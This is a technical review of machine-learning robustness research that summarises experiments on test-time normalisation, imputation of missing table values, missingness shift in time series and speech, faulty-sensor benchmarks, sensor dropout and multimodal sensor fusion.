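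Mintun and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues showing that re-estimating a network's normalisation statistics can, by itself, considerably reduce errors on corrupted pictures. To study augmentation, Mintun and colleagues took one trained network and re-estimated its statistics on pictures altered by each of their 512 schemes, instead of training on each scheme. The distance between scheme and corruption still predicted the errors, though less well than it had with training. Part of the benefit of augmentation may therefore come from getting these statistics right.

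The two-sensor example shows what rescaling the inputs can and cannot fix. Suppose the rule with weights 4 and 1 re-estimates each sensor's mean and standard deviation from a large batch of unlabelled readings, then rescales the readings so that both match their training values.

| Situation | Error with old statistics | Error after re-estimating | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads 1 too high | 16.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
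| A is stuck at +1 | 49.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A is noisy | 27.4% | 23.8% | 13.3% |
| Nothing is wrong, but 90% of cases are class +1 | 1.3% | 29.5% | 0.7% |

Re-estimating removes a constant offset and turns a stuck reading into a steady zero, so that the rule falls back on sensor B. When A is noisy, re-estimating shrinks its readings, which lowers their influence somewhat, but the rule still gives A about twice B's weight when it should give A about a quarter of B's weight. Only retraining on noisy examples, or knowing how much noise there is, would correct that.

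The last row shows the main danger. When nine cases in ten belong to one class, the average reading is high because that class is common. Without labels, the adaptation can't distinguish this from a change in the sensor, so it subtracts the high average, and the rule then gets a third of the common class wrong. A wildlife camera that photographed mostly deer for a week would have this problem.

Re-estimating also needs many inputs from the same condition. One picture gives a poor estimate, and a batch that mixes fog and sunshine gives statistics that suit neither. The method of Schneider and colleagues lets the user set how far to move from the stored values towards the new ones. A smaller move limits the damage from a bad estimate but also limits the correction.

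Other methods change more of the network. Some keep training it during use on a side task that needs no labels. Others adjust it to make its predictions on the new inputs more confident, which works only if those predictions are already mostly right. The vision-language models tested by Sui and colleagues usually stayed confident when corruption made their answers wrong, and making such a model more confident would reinforce its mistakes along with its correct answers.

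## Experiments with missing measurements in tables, time series and speech

According to the consistency theorems, filling in missing values with a constant is enough for a flexible learner with unlimited data. Real tables have limited data, so only experiments can show how much accuracy improves with better guesses.

### How much good imputation helps

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, tested imputation with about a million training runs. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random from 19 tables of numerical attributes. They chose random deletion because it is the easiest case for imputation, so any benefit should be smaller when values go missing in other ways. The models predicted a number, not a class, so the results apply to classifiers only by analogy.

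The study filled the gaps with the attribute's mean, a linear prediction from the other attributes, a formula that assumes normally distributed attributes, or random forests. It then trained three models on the filled tables: a small neural network, a larger network for tables called SAINT, and the boosted-tree model XGBoost. Each model ran with and without extra inputs marking which values were missing. The study fitted each filling method on the training rows alone, then used it on the test rows too. Some earlier benchmarks had used the test rows for fitting, or had fitted a separate filling method to them, which creates a shift between training and testing.

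Le Morvan and Varoquaux scored both the filled-in values and the final predictions by R², the share of variation explained (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always answering the mean). For each table and model, they fitted a line to 40 results, from four imputers and ten random splits of the data. The line's slope, which is the gain in prediction R² per unit gain in imputation R², rarely exceeded 0.1 and averaged about 0.025 or less for XGBoost. With half the values missing, the best imputer's R² was on average 0.3 higher than that of filling in the mean. At a slope of 0.025, that improvement would raise XGBoost's prediction R² by 0.0075.

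Indicators reduced the value of good imputation further. On a table of bicycle rentals with half the values missing, the small neural network had a slope of 0.23 without indicators and −0.01 with them.

The indicators also improved the predictions, which is odd because randomly placed gaps contain no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suspect that the best rule jumps at filled-in values and that an indicator makes the jump easier to learn. The earlier example had such a jump, because a genuine 0 and a 0 written into a gap called for opposite answers. To test whether the position of the gaps mattered, they shuffled the indicators within each row, which kept the number of gaps but scrambled which attributes they belonged to. The shuffled indicators made both neural networks worse and left XGBoost unchanged.

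XGBoost can also handle missing values without imputation, using the method that Josse and colleagues recommend for trees. With half the values missing and no indicators, it did better this way than with any of the four imputation methods. This fits the advice of Bertsimas and colleagues to make filled-in values easy to recognize. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux made larger values more likely to be missing, better imputation lowered the accuracy of XGBoost and SAINT without indicators on average, mainly because filling in the mean left a trace of which values had been missing that the models could use.

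Good imputation helped most with the small neural network. It also helped more reliably when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with ones that depended linearly on the attributes. Even the strongest combination, XGBoost with indicators and random-forest imputation, came first on only four of the 19 tables.

Le Morvan and Varoquaux cite similar evidence on classifiers. Shadbahr and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of imputation method had a statistically significant but small effect on classification. Paterakis and colleagues (2024), who tested software that builds models automatically, recommended filling gaps with the mean or the most common value and adding indicators for missing values by default, since no other method did significantly better.

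### Whether tabular foundation models change this

A tabular foundation model is a network trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a labelled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The best-known family is TabPFN. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a paper by TabPFN's developers, claims that such models have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables, and that the second version, TabPFN v2, already handled missing values.

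In *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 methods on 43 classification data sets with missing values. They trained their own model, PFN-Flow, on artificial tables with realistic gaps.

| Method | AUC, up to 10% missing (33 data sets) | AUC, over 10% missing (10 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| PFN-Flow | 0.869 | 0.817 |
| Best boosted trees with imputation | 0.866 | 0.811 |
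| CatBoost (boosted trees), gaps left in place | 0.864 | 0.803 |
| TabPFN, gaps left in place | 0.855 | 0.799 |

TabPFN did not outperform boosted trees in this comparison, but the differences are small, and each method's AUC varied by more than 0.1 between data sets. PFN-Flow had the highest average, but other methods often beat it: its average rank was 16.8 out of 50 in the first group and 11.4 in the second. The comparison predates TabPFN-3, which may do better.

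Le Morvan and Varoquaux's main finding still holds with the new models. The best imputer raised CatBoost's AUC by only 0.002 on the data sets with few missing values, and it took 161 seconds per thousand rows, while CatBoost alone took 37. PFN-Flow took 0.06 seconds, not counting its long training beforehand.

The difficult choice in training foundation models is which gaps to put in the artificial tables. In real records, one gap often causes another. Someone who skips the question "Do you smoke?" will also leave "Cigarettes per day" blank. Liang and colleagues trained a second version of their model without such linked gaps, and its AUC was 0.003 lower on data sets with few gaps and 0.011 lower on those with many. This is modest evidence that training on realistic gaps helps, especially as the larger difference comes from only ten data sets.

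Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a network called TabImpute to fill in missing values and tested it on 42 data sets with 11 kinds of gap, nine of them missing not at random. The version trained only on completely random gaps was the most robust across all 11. Training on one kind after another made the network forget the earlier kinds, and training on a mixture made it concentrate on one of them. Their explanation is that random deletion sometimes produces the same patterns as the structured mechanisms, so it covers many of their patterns. When they knew the mechanism in advance, though, a network trained on that mechanism did better. They scored the filled-in values rather than a classifier's predictions, and Le Morvan and Varoquaux's slopes suggest that only a small part of any gain in filling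 in values carries over to prediction.

### Hiding extra values during training

Le Morvan and Varoquaux trained and tested each model with the same rate and kind of missing values. In use, a classifier often faces missingness shift, where the rate or kind of missing values differs from training, and the new pattern may be unknown when the classifier is trained. Lee, Kang and Kim (2025) prepare for this in *MIRRAMS* by hiding some of the observed values in the training rows.

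Their network has a learned code for "missing" for each attribute, so it needs no imputation. For every training row, which may already have gaps, the program makes a second copy and hides each attribute with a probability of 20%. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(y, f(x)\big) + 15\,\ell\big(y, f(m(x))\big) + 15\,\ell\big(\hat{y}(x), f(m(x))\big)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{c}(x)\ge 0.95],$$

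where *x* is the row as recorded, *m*(*x*) the copy with extra gaps, *f* the network and ℓ the cross-entropy. The first term is ordinary training. The next one makes the network predict the true label from the reduced row as well. The last one takes the network's own answer for the fuller row, ŷ, as the target for the reduced row, but only if its confidence ĉ in that answer was at least 95%. Because the last term does not use the true label, it also works on rows that have none.

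Lee and colleagues tested the method on ten two-class data sets of 200 to 45,211 rows. They deleted 0%, 15% or 30% of the values from the training data and, separately, from the test data, under each of the three missingness mechanisms. The table gives the average AUC, as a percentage, for values missing at random.

| Method | Complete training and test data | 30% missing in test, none in training | 30% in test, 15% in training | 30% in test, 30% in training |
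|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRRAMS | 91.9 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| XGBoost | 91.2 | 75.3 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| CatBoost | 89.8 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| SAINT | 90.0 | 82.4 | 85.9 | 85.9 |

XGBoost lost 16 points on incomplete test rows when it had trained on complete rows, and it recovered 11 of them when 15% of the training values were missing too. This is probably because its trees choose a branch for incomplete rows by checking which branch works better in training, and complete rows provide no examples for that choice. Training on rows with gaps lowered XGBoost's AUC on complete test rows only from 91.2 to 90.3.

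MIRRAMS led the best other method by 3.6 points when the training data was complete, but by only about one point when it already had gaps. XGBoost was slightly ahead in one case, with 15% of values missing in training and none in testing (90.3 against 90.1). On a table of census data for predicting income, XGBoost also beat MIRRAMS, 91.5 to 91.2, when 15% of values were missing in both training and testing. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having gaps in the training data. Lee and colleagues trained XGBoost and CatBoost without hiding extra values, so the results do not show how much their three-part formula helps beyond simply deleting values from copies of the training rows.

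Hiding extra values did not seem to lower performance on complete data. When Lee and colleagues removed one of the two added terms, the AUC on complete data fell from 91.9 to 90.8 or 91.4, depending on the term. In a check on three data sets, however, hiding too many values lowered performance.

They also point out that random hiding can produce every possible missingness pattern, so it covers whatever gaps the test data may have. However, it may produce some patterns very rarely. Suppose a machine has 14 sensors, and a cable fault always disconnects the same seven. Hiding each attribute with a probability of 20% produces exactly that pattern in 0.2⁷ × 0.8⁷ of the training copies, or about three in a million. A developer who knows about the cable fault would do better to hide those seven sensors' readings together.

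### Scattered gaps and long gaps in time series

In a time series, the arrangement of the missing readings matters as well as their number. If a heart-rate monitor loses 30% of its readings at random moments, the average gap is only 1.4 readings long, and a straight line between the neighbouring readings usually fills it well. If it loses 30% in one stretch, an entire episode may disappear.

Developers commonly train several classifiers, compare them on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) and use the one that performs best. If the gaps in the validation data follow a different pattern from those that occur in use, developers may choose the wrong classifier. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*.

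The experiment used 64 public data sets and had three candidates:

- *1NN-DTW* finds the most similar training series, allowing for stretches and compressions in time, and copies its label.
- *MiniRocket* passes the series through about 10,000 small filters and feeds the results to a linear classifier.
- *A random forest* uses ten summary statistics, such as the mean, the slope and the last value.

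Zhao and colleagues trained all three on complete series. They then removed between 5% and 30% of the readings from the validation and test series, either at scattered points or in one block, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. A block that reached the end of the series continued at the start, so every reading was equally likely to be removed under both patterns. They repeated the experiment with five random splits.

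They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes. The last column of the table shows how far the chosen classifier fell short of the candidate that did best on the test data.

| Gaps in validation data | Gaps in test data | Balanced accuracy of the chosen classifier | Shortfall from the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Scattered | 79.4% | 2.1 points |
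| Block | Scattered | 77.6% | 3.9 points |
| Block | Block | 67.9% | 2.5 points |
| Scattered | Block | 67.4% | 2.9 points |

A mismatched pattern led to an average loss of 1.14 points, and the chosen classifier did worse on 49 of the 64 data sets. There was no loss with 5% of readings missing, but the loss was 0.61 points with 10% missing, 1.19 with 20% and 2.46 with 30%. Almost all of the loss occurred when the test gaps were scattered, where it averaged 1.84 points and reached 4.2 with 30% missing. When the test gaps were blocks, the loss was 0.44 points, which could be due to chance.

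The lopsided result probably depends more on which classifiers were compared than on the type of gap. MiniRocket was the best classifier in 84% of the tests with scattered gaps, so there was little reason to choose another. With block gaps it was best in about 70%, and validation on block gaps more often favoured 1NN-DTW or the random forest. When those choices were then tested on scattered gaps, 1NN-DTW was on average 10.5 points below the best candidate and the random forest 14.5 points below. The loss from choosing MiniRocket by mistake was much smaller. The pattern of losses could be different for a set of candidates in which no classifier is best so often.

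In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept each block within the series instead of letting it wrap around. The average loss rose to 1.67 points, and this time the loss with block gaps in the test data, 1.10 points, was statistically significant. Scattered gaps caused the larger loss in both experiments, but the loss from block gaps was near zero only in the earlier one.

These experiments test only the coverage of the validation data. Every classifier was trained on complete series, so the results cannot show whether training on gaps of the right shape would have helped. The gaps also hurt performance much more than choosing the wrong classifier did. Even the best candidate for each data set averaged 81.5% with scattered gaps and 70.4% with blocks.

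### Missing parts of a speech signal

Speech recognisers have long faced a related problem, because noise can drown out part of the signal. They usually receive sound as a grid in which each cell holds the energy in one frequency band over a short time, often about a hundredth of a second. Most of the energy in speech falls in a small part of the grid, so even in loud noise some cells contain almost only speech.

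*Robust Automatic Speech Recognition with Missing and Unreliable Acoustic Data* (Cooke, Green and colleagues, 2001) describes a recogniser that uses a mask to mark each time-frequency cell as reliable (mostly speech) or unreliable (mostly noise), and treats the unreliable cells as missing. Recognisers of that period described each speech sound by a mixture of Gaussian curves over the cells, so the missing cells can be left out of the formula, as in the hand-gesture experiment of Ahmad and Tresp.

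But a noisy cell still says something about the speech in it. Since noise adds energy, the speech can hardly have been louder than the total. For a speech sound *q* whose mixture has components *k* with weights *c<sub>k</sub>*, means *μ<sub>ki</sub>* and variances *σ<sub>ki</sub>*², the evidence is then proportional to

$$\sum_k c_k \prod_{i\in R} N(x_i;\mu_{ki},\sigma_{ki}^2)\prod_{i\in U}\int_{-\infty}^{x_i} N(s;\mu_{ki},\sigma_{ki}^2)\,ds,$$

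where *R* is the set of reliable cells, *U* the set of unreliable ones and *x<sub>i</sub>* the recorded energy. For a reliable cell the recogniser uses the value itself, and for an unreliable one it uses the probability that the sound would be no louder than the recorded value.

Suppose that in one high-frequency band the sound "s" has an average energy of 60 and the sound "m" an average of 30, both with a standard deviation of 5. The recorded energy is 55. If that is all speech, it favours "s" by about 163,000 to 1. If it is mostly noise, the recogniser should instead compare how often each sound has an energy below 55. This is true of "m" practically always and of "s" 16% of the time, so the recording favours "m" by about 6 to 1, whereas ignoring it would favour neither.

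Cooke and colleagues tested marginalisation on spoken digits with added noise. It did much better than spectral subtraction, a standard technique that estimates the noise and subtracts it. Using the upper limits improved it further. Marginalisation also beat a version that filled in the unreliable cells, although the filled-in grid could be passed to an ordinary recogniser.

The method depends heavily on the mask. Cooke and colleagues derived theirs from simple estimates of the noise, which work better for a steady hum than for a second voice that changes as fast as the first. In the example, wrongly marking the noisy cell as reliable is the more harmful error, because it gives the recogniser evidence of 163,000 to 1 for a sound that may not be there. Wrongly marking a clean cell as unreliable mainly loses information.

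A further drawback was that many recognisers worked better on clean speech with cepstral coefficients, which combine all the frequency bands. Noise in one band then contaminates every coefficient, leaving no clean cells to pick out.

Neural networks trained on noisy speech largely replaced this approach, extending the idea of multi-style training. In *An Investigation of Deep Neural Networks for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, Seltzer, Yu and Wang (2013) found that such a network matched the best results on a standard test of noisy read speech without treating the noise separately. *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) uses masks only in training, so no mask has to be estimated when the recogniser is in use. It hides random frequency bands and stretches of time in the grids so that the network learns to manage without them.

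OpenAI trained the speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied audio. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) added white noise and pub noise to recordings of people reading aloud and compared Whisper with 14 models trained mainly on such recordings. Several of these models did better than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them did worse than Whisper once the pub noise came within 10 decibels of the speech. Whisper also differs from them in ways other than its training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of variety. The test also leaves out the change in a speaker's own voice that Weinstein and colleagues found in cockpit noise.

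### When to fill in, ignore or hide values

If the training data has gaps like those the classifier will meet in use, filling each gap with a crude value and adding an indicator that marks it gets most of the available accuracy, as does a tree method that handles gaps itself. Careful imputation is worth trying with a linear model or a small network, particularly when the outcome depends almost linearly on the attributes.

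If the training data is complete but the inputs in use will have missing values, hiding values during training is the first thing to try. It improved XGBoost by 11 points, the largest gain in any of these experiments on tables, and required only gaps in the training rows. If the expected failures are known, the hidden values should resemble them. The validation data needs the same gaps.

Ignoring bad values works best when they can be identified and either retraining is impossible or the noise is too unpredictable to imitate in training. It also requires a model of how the attributes are distributed in each class, which older speech recognisers had.

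Filling in a value also requires knowing that the original is missing or wrong. If a sensor sticks at a plausible reading, no value is missing, and a classifier trained to handle only missing values will treat the reading as correct. Training on examples of stuck readings can help without a fault detector, as training on noisy speech did without a mask.

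## Experiments with faulty and lost sensors

Brandt and colleagues used a benchmark called MuViS-C to measure how much faulty sensors harm a model's estimates. The benchmark covers virtual sensing, which uses existing sensors to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as a tyre's temperature from the car's movements and the driver's inputs. These models estimate numbers rather than choose between classes, so the results apply to classifiers only by analogy. But the benchmark includes far more kinds of fault than the classifier studies do.

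### Ten faults, one sensor at a time

The nine data sets come from six fields. In two of them, the model estimates the concentration of fine particles in Beijing's air. In one it estimates heart rate from a wristband, in one the charge left in a battery, and in one a chemical concentration in a simulated plant with 33 sensors. In three it estimates the sideways speed of racing cars from recordings, and the last is the tyre data.

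Each input is a short window of readings from all the sensors. Brandt and colleagues rescaled every sensor to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then corrupted only one sensor. The severity *s* takes 20 values from 0.05 to 1. In the table, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the reading at step *t* of a window with *T* steps, counted from zero. The example uses a thermometer whose readings have an average of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, at severity 0.4. The last column gives the average rise in error over all models, sensors and severities.

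| Fault | Corrupted reading | Thermometer at *s* = 0.4 | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck reading | 3*s* | Shows 26 °C whatever happens | 92% |
| Offset | *x<sub>t</sub>* + 3*s* | Reads 6 °C too high | 81% |
| Linear drift | *x<sub>t</sub>* + 3*s* · *t*/(*T* − 1) | Right at the start of the window, 6 °C too high at the end | 55% |
| Noise | *x<sub>t</sub>* plus a normal error with standard deviation 3*s* | Random errors with a standard deviation of 6 °C | 55% |
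| Scaling | *x<sub>t</sub>* · (1 + 2*s*) | Shows 29 °C when it is 25 °C | 46% |
| Outliers | With probability 0.3*s*, *x<sub>t</sub>* plus a random number between −3 and 3 | 12% of readings are off by up to 15 °C | 19% |
| Saturation | *x<sub>t</sub>*, limited to the range ±3(1 − *s*) | Never shows less than 11 °C or more than 29 °C | 13% |

The remaining three are variants: drift that speeds up (45%), scaling that grows during the window (29%) and a softer saturation (7%).

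The ranking of the faults depends partly on how the severity scale works. Saturation changes very little until it is severe. At severity 0.5 it affects about 13% of normally distributed readings. A stuck sensor loses its whole signal even at the lowest severity, and higher severities only change the value it sticks at.

Brandt and colleagues measure error by the RMSE, the square root of the average squared error. If *D* is the set of faults, *C* the set of sensors and *S* the set of severities, the mean performance under corruption is

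$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{|D|\,|C|\,|S|}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{s\in S}\text{RMSE}_{d,c,s}.$$

Dividing this by the model's error on clean data gives a relative measure, rPC, where 1 means the error is unchanged and 2 means it doubled.

The experiments compared two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, with four neural networks. ModernTCN slides filters along the time axis, and xLSTM-Mixer carries a memory from step to step. TST is a transformer that weighs the time steps against each other, and PatchTSMixer cuts the series into patches and mixes them with simple layers. In the first two columns below, a 1 would mean that a model had the lowest error on every data set.

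| Model | Clean error | Error under faults | Error under faults ÷ own clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 1.40 | 2.11 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| TST | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.40 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data but lost the most accuracy when a sensor failed. The boosted trees held up well without special training, and xLSTM-Mixer came close to them. Brandt and colleagues attribute the trees' robustness to the assumptions built into tree models but did not test which ones matter. A likely reason is that a tree only compares readings with thresholds. A reading far outside the normal range falls into the same branch as one at the edge of it, so it can't push the estimate arbitrarily far.

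The averages hide large differences between data sets. On heart rate, faults more than doubled ModernTCN's error, but at 5.3 beats per minute it was still well below XGBoost's 12.4. On tyre temperature, ModernTCN was the worst model, with an error of 11.4 against XGBoost's 4.4. The relative increase in error also depends on how accurate a model was on clean data. In the chemical plant, faults raised XGBoost's error by less than 1%, but even on clean data its error was about three quarters of that from always predicting the mean. On the battery data, ModernTCN's error rose ninefold but was still only a third of the error from predicting the mean.

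Every model did worse than always predicting the average under at least one combination of fault and sensor. This happened on all nine data sets for five of the six models, and on seven for xLSTM-Mixer. Several networks reached that point at severity 0.05, almost certainly because of the stuck reading, which at that severity holds the sensor close to its average and so removes its information. An offset of the same severity is barely noticeable. These results therefore mean that some estimates depended on a single sensor, not that a slight disturbance ruined them.

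### Sensor dropout

One remedy for a model that depends too much on one sensor is to remove that sensor occasionally during training. The idea goes back to gesture recognition, where Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, combined video of the hands, depth images, body posture and sound. They argued that a single network trained on all these signals from the start tends to overfit some, underfit others and learn accidental links between them. So they trained a separate network for each channel, joined the similar ones early and the rest late, and dropped whole channels at random while training the joined network. They wanted it to learn how the channels relate while keeping each channel useful on its own.

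Brandt and colleagues tested a simpler version, which works on any set of sensors:

1. Take a training example and pick at random which sensors to keep.
2. Replace the readings of the other sensors with their average, which is zero after rescaling.
3. Let the network predict from what is left, and correct it with the unchanged label.
4. Pick a new set of sensors the next time the example comes up.

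In use, a separate monitor has to notice that a sensor has failed and put the same average in its place.

They applied this to the transformer, TST, and compared it with two other ways of making a model robust. Adversarial training adds windows to the training data with the small changes that most increase the model's error. Fault pretraining first teaches a network to reconstruct sensor readings that have been blanked, shifted or made noisy, and then trains only a final layer for the task. Errors in the table are scaled so that the ordinary transformer's error on clean data is 100. The right-hand column shows results with a monitor that always detects the faulty sensor and replaces its readings with the sensor's average.

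| Model | Clean data | Undetected faults | Faulty sensor replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 | 172 | 172 |
| With sensor dropout | 127 | 188 | 131 |
| With adversarial training | 133 | 166 | 169 |
| With fault pretraining | 120 | 153 | 146 |
| XGBoost, for comparison | 109 | 140 | 148 |

When the monitor works, sensor dropout nearly removes the loss in accuracy. When faults went undetected, the average error was higher with dropout than without it. Dropout prepares a network for an absent sensor, not for an offset or a stuck reading. In the two-sensor example, hiding each sensor half the time in training changes the ratio of the weights from 4:1 to 2:1. With sensor A stuck at +1, this lowers the error only from 49.9% to 42.1%.

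The monitor is not much use on its own either. The ordinary transformer did no better when the faulty sensor was replaced than it did on average when the fault went undetected, because many faults are mild and a mildly faulty sensor still carries information.

All three methods raised the error on clean data, by 20% to 33% on average. The increase was largest for heart rate, where the error rose from 6.9 beats per minute to between 12.1 and 15.5. However, adversarial training slightly improved the clean-data results for air quality and tyre temperature.

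Sensor dropout probably hurts performance partly because this version drops sensors so often. It chooses among all possible sets of sensors with equal probability, so a typical training example lacks half its sensors. The racing cars have 22 sensors, which makes over four million possible sets, only one of them complete. Training therefore included a complete input at most a few times, but Brandt and colleagues tested the network with 21 or 22 working sensors. A version that keeps most examples complete should reduce the loss in performance.

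On these figures, and with a perfect monitor, a sensor would have to be out of action about 40% of the time before dropout lowered the average error. Anyone with a reliable monitor can instead keep both networks and switch to the dropout-trained one only when the monitor detects a fault. This avoids the extra error that dropout training causes on clean inputs, but requires storing a second model.

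### Classifiers that combine several streams

The widest evidence on how classifiers cope with lost and corrupted streams comes from *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained over 7,000 networks to test nine training methods, including ordinary training on all the data pooled together. In one task, the classifier uses video and sound to recognise seven actions, such as eating, swimming or opening a door, performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. It trains on two of these groups and is tested on the third, so its inputs are unfamiliar even before a stream is lost or corrupted.

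| Input in the test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Change over the nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Clean video and sound | 68.9% | – |
| Wind noise in the sound | 68.2% | +0.1 to −4.2 points |
| Blurred video | 60.1% | −8.0 to −12.8 points |
| Video only | 67.1% | −0.3 to −3.2 points |
| Sound only | 28.5% | −36.5 to −43.9 points |

Most of the information is in the video. To check that this was not just the result of a weak sound network, Dong and colleagues tried a much stronger one, and its accuracy on sound alone was still 28.5%.

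The ranking on clean data was a poor guide to the ranking on blurred video. The same method came first on both, but the second-place method fell to seventh and the eighth-place method rose to third. The rank correlation across all nine methods was 0.35. Dong and colleagues reasonably conclude that clean results do not reliably predict robustness, but the clean ranking was itself uncertain. Only three points of accuracy separated the best method from the worst, and a single method's accuracy varied by one to two points between repeated runs.

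They also tried a mild form of sensor dropout, which hides the video or the sound in some training examples and keeps others complete. Accuracy with both streams stayed at 68.9%. It rose from 67.1% to 68.2% with video only, and from 28.5% to 32.7% with sound only. So dropout need not reduce accuracy when all sensors work, provided complete examples remain common in training. But the gain with sound only is small compared with the 36-point gap that remains between sound only and both streams.

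A second task is closer to industrial use. The classifier decides from vibration and sound whether a motor is healthy or has one of five faults, so guessing gives 16.7% accuracy. Dong and colleagues trained it at one rotation speed and tested it at another. Two of the special methods are RNA-Net, which keeps the signals from the two streams equally strong, and MBCD, which trains networks to learn from each other and includes a form of dropout.

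| Method | Both streams | Vibration lost | Sound lost | Random noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.1% | 20.1% | 46.3% | 16.8% |
| RNA-Net | 56.1% | 16.1% | 67.6% | 23.3% |
| MBCD | 63.3% | 53.1% | 16.2% | 17.2% |

RNA-Net fails without vibration and does better without sound, whereas MBCD fails without sound, even though both learned from the same recordings. As with the two thermometers of Zhu and colleagues, the training data did not determine which sensor a model would rely on. A developer can find out only by removing each sensor in turn and testing the model. MBCD's failure also shows that some dropout in training does not guarantee that a model will work without any given sensor.

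Added noise reduced the accuracy of all nine methods to between 16.6% and 27.6% on the motor task. In a third task, judging from video, sound and text whether a speaker is positive or negative, similar noise lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. The classifiers in that task were trained on English and tested on Chinese, and removing the text never lowered accuracy and usually raised it. After such a change, an input that used to be informative may lower accuracy.

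Recording data in more conditions helped more than switching to a better method. For the motor, training at three speeds instead of one raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 42.6% to 69.9%, averaged over all the tests. The best special method added another 8.3 points. The comparison is a little unfair because training at three speeds also used three times as much data.

### When a bad sensor spoils a good one

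The action-recognition results suggest that an extra sensor can do harm when its signal is noisy, although people usually add sensors to make a system safer. Seven of the nine methods were more accurate with no sound than with wind noise in the sound. The differences were at most 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs for any one method, but most were in the same direction.

The harm can be larger in cars that combine cameras with LiDAR. The task is usually 3D object detection, which means locating each vehicle or pedestrian in space and naming its class. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors on a standard set of city drives with ten corruptions, each at three severities. Some corruptions affect one kind of sensor, such as cutting the LiDAR's 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4, or dropping camera frames. Others affect how the sensors fit together,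 such as spatial misalignment, which puts the LiDAR and cameras out of line by one to three degrees. The score is again the detector's result on corrupted data divided by its result on clean data.

How a detector combines its sensors seems to matter a great deal:

- *TransFusion* starts its search for objects from the LiDAR points alone, so damage to the LiDAR data hits it especially hard.
- *DeepInteraction* lets the two kinds of data influence each other early and equally, and a fault in either one spreads.
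- *BEVFusion* relies on the exact geometry between cameras and LiDAR from an early stage, which makes it sensitive to misalignment.
- *SparseFusion* runs nearly separate detectors for the two kinds of data and exchanges a little information at the end. It came second.
- *CMT* also keeps the two apart for longer, and it trained with sensors missing at random. It was the most robust of the five.

Sensor dropout may explain CMT's lead, but the detectors differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show it. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test because it alters one existing detector, BEVFusion. The altered version averages the camera and LiDAR data when both are present and passes on whichever is left when one is absent. It trains on every example three times, once with both kinds of data, once with LiDAR only and once with cameras only. The scores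 below run from 0 to 1 and combine how many objects the detector finds with how accurately it describes them. The last column averages the results over five corruptions at three severities.

| Detector | Cameras and LiDAR | LiDAR only | Cameras only | Corrupted data, both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.703 | 0.536 | 0.107 | 0.527 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.244 | 0.532 |
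| UniBEV | 0.685 | 0.653 | 0.424 | 0.525 |

Without cameras, the original BEVFusion lost about a quarter of its score, even though the LiDAR was still working. The retrained version lost almost nothing, and its score on clean data was less than one point lower on a 100-point scale. On corrupted data, however, the three detectors scored almost the same. As with sensor dropout in MuViS-C, training with missing sensors helped when sensors were missing but did little when their data was wrong or degraded.

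A degraded sensor can make a combination of sensors perform worse than one good sensor alone. With its cameras intact, UniBEV, a rival design, scored 0.398 with only four LiDAR beams and 0.424 with no LiDAR. Most of the other corruptions in these tests affect both kinds of sensor, so they do not allow the same comparison.

In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, a summary of his research on robots, Mohan (2026) describes the same failure in the related task of labeling every point in a scene and separating the individual objects. He reports that corrupted data can lower the scores of leading systems by 5 to 16 points, and that combining a corrupted sensor with a clean one can be worse than using the clean one alone.

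### Weighing each sensor by its reliability

The obvious answer is to give a sensor less influence while it is unreliable. In the two-sensor example, adjusting the weights when sensor A became noisy cut the error from 27.4% to 13.3%. Reliability-weighted fusion tries to get this benefit without being told the condition. It estimates the variance σ² of each sensor's error afresh for each input *x* and gives sensor *i* the weight

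$$w_i(x) = \frac{1/\hat\sigma_i^2(x)}{\sum_j 1/\hat\sigma_j^2(x)}.$$

If a camera's estimated variance rises from 1 to 9 while the LiDAR's stays at 1, the camera's weight in the decision falls from a half to a tenth. Neural networks usually apply these weights to internal signals rather than raw readings, but the principle is the same.

Mohan's system estimates how uncertain the camera data are from how far their internal representations diverge, and reduces their influence before combining them with the LiDAR data. He reports that it loses 1.2 points when sensors fail, while a strong system without the weighting loses about 5. When the sensors had drifted out of alignment, his system scored 4.5 to 12.6 points higher than competing systems. On clean data it did about as well as the strong system and ran six times faster. Other groups would need to repeat these results, which come from one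 researcher testing his own method. As he describes it, the system reduces only the cameras' influence, which would not help when the LiDAR is faulty.

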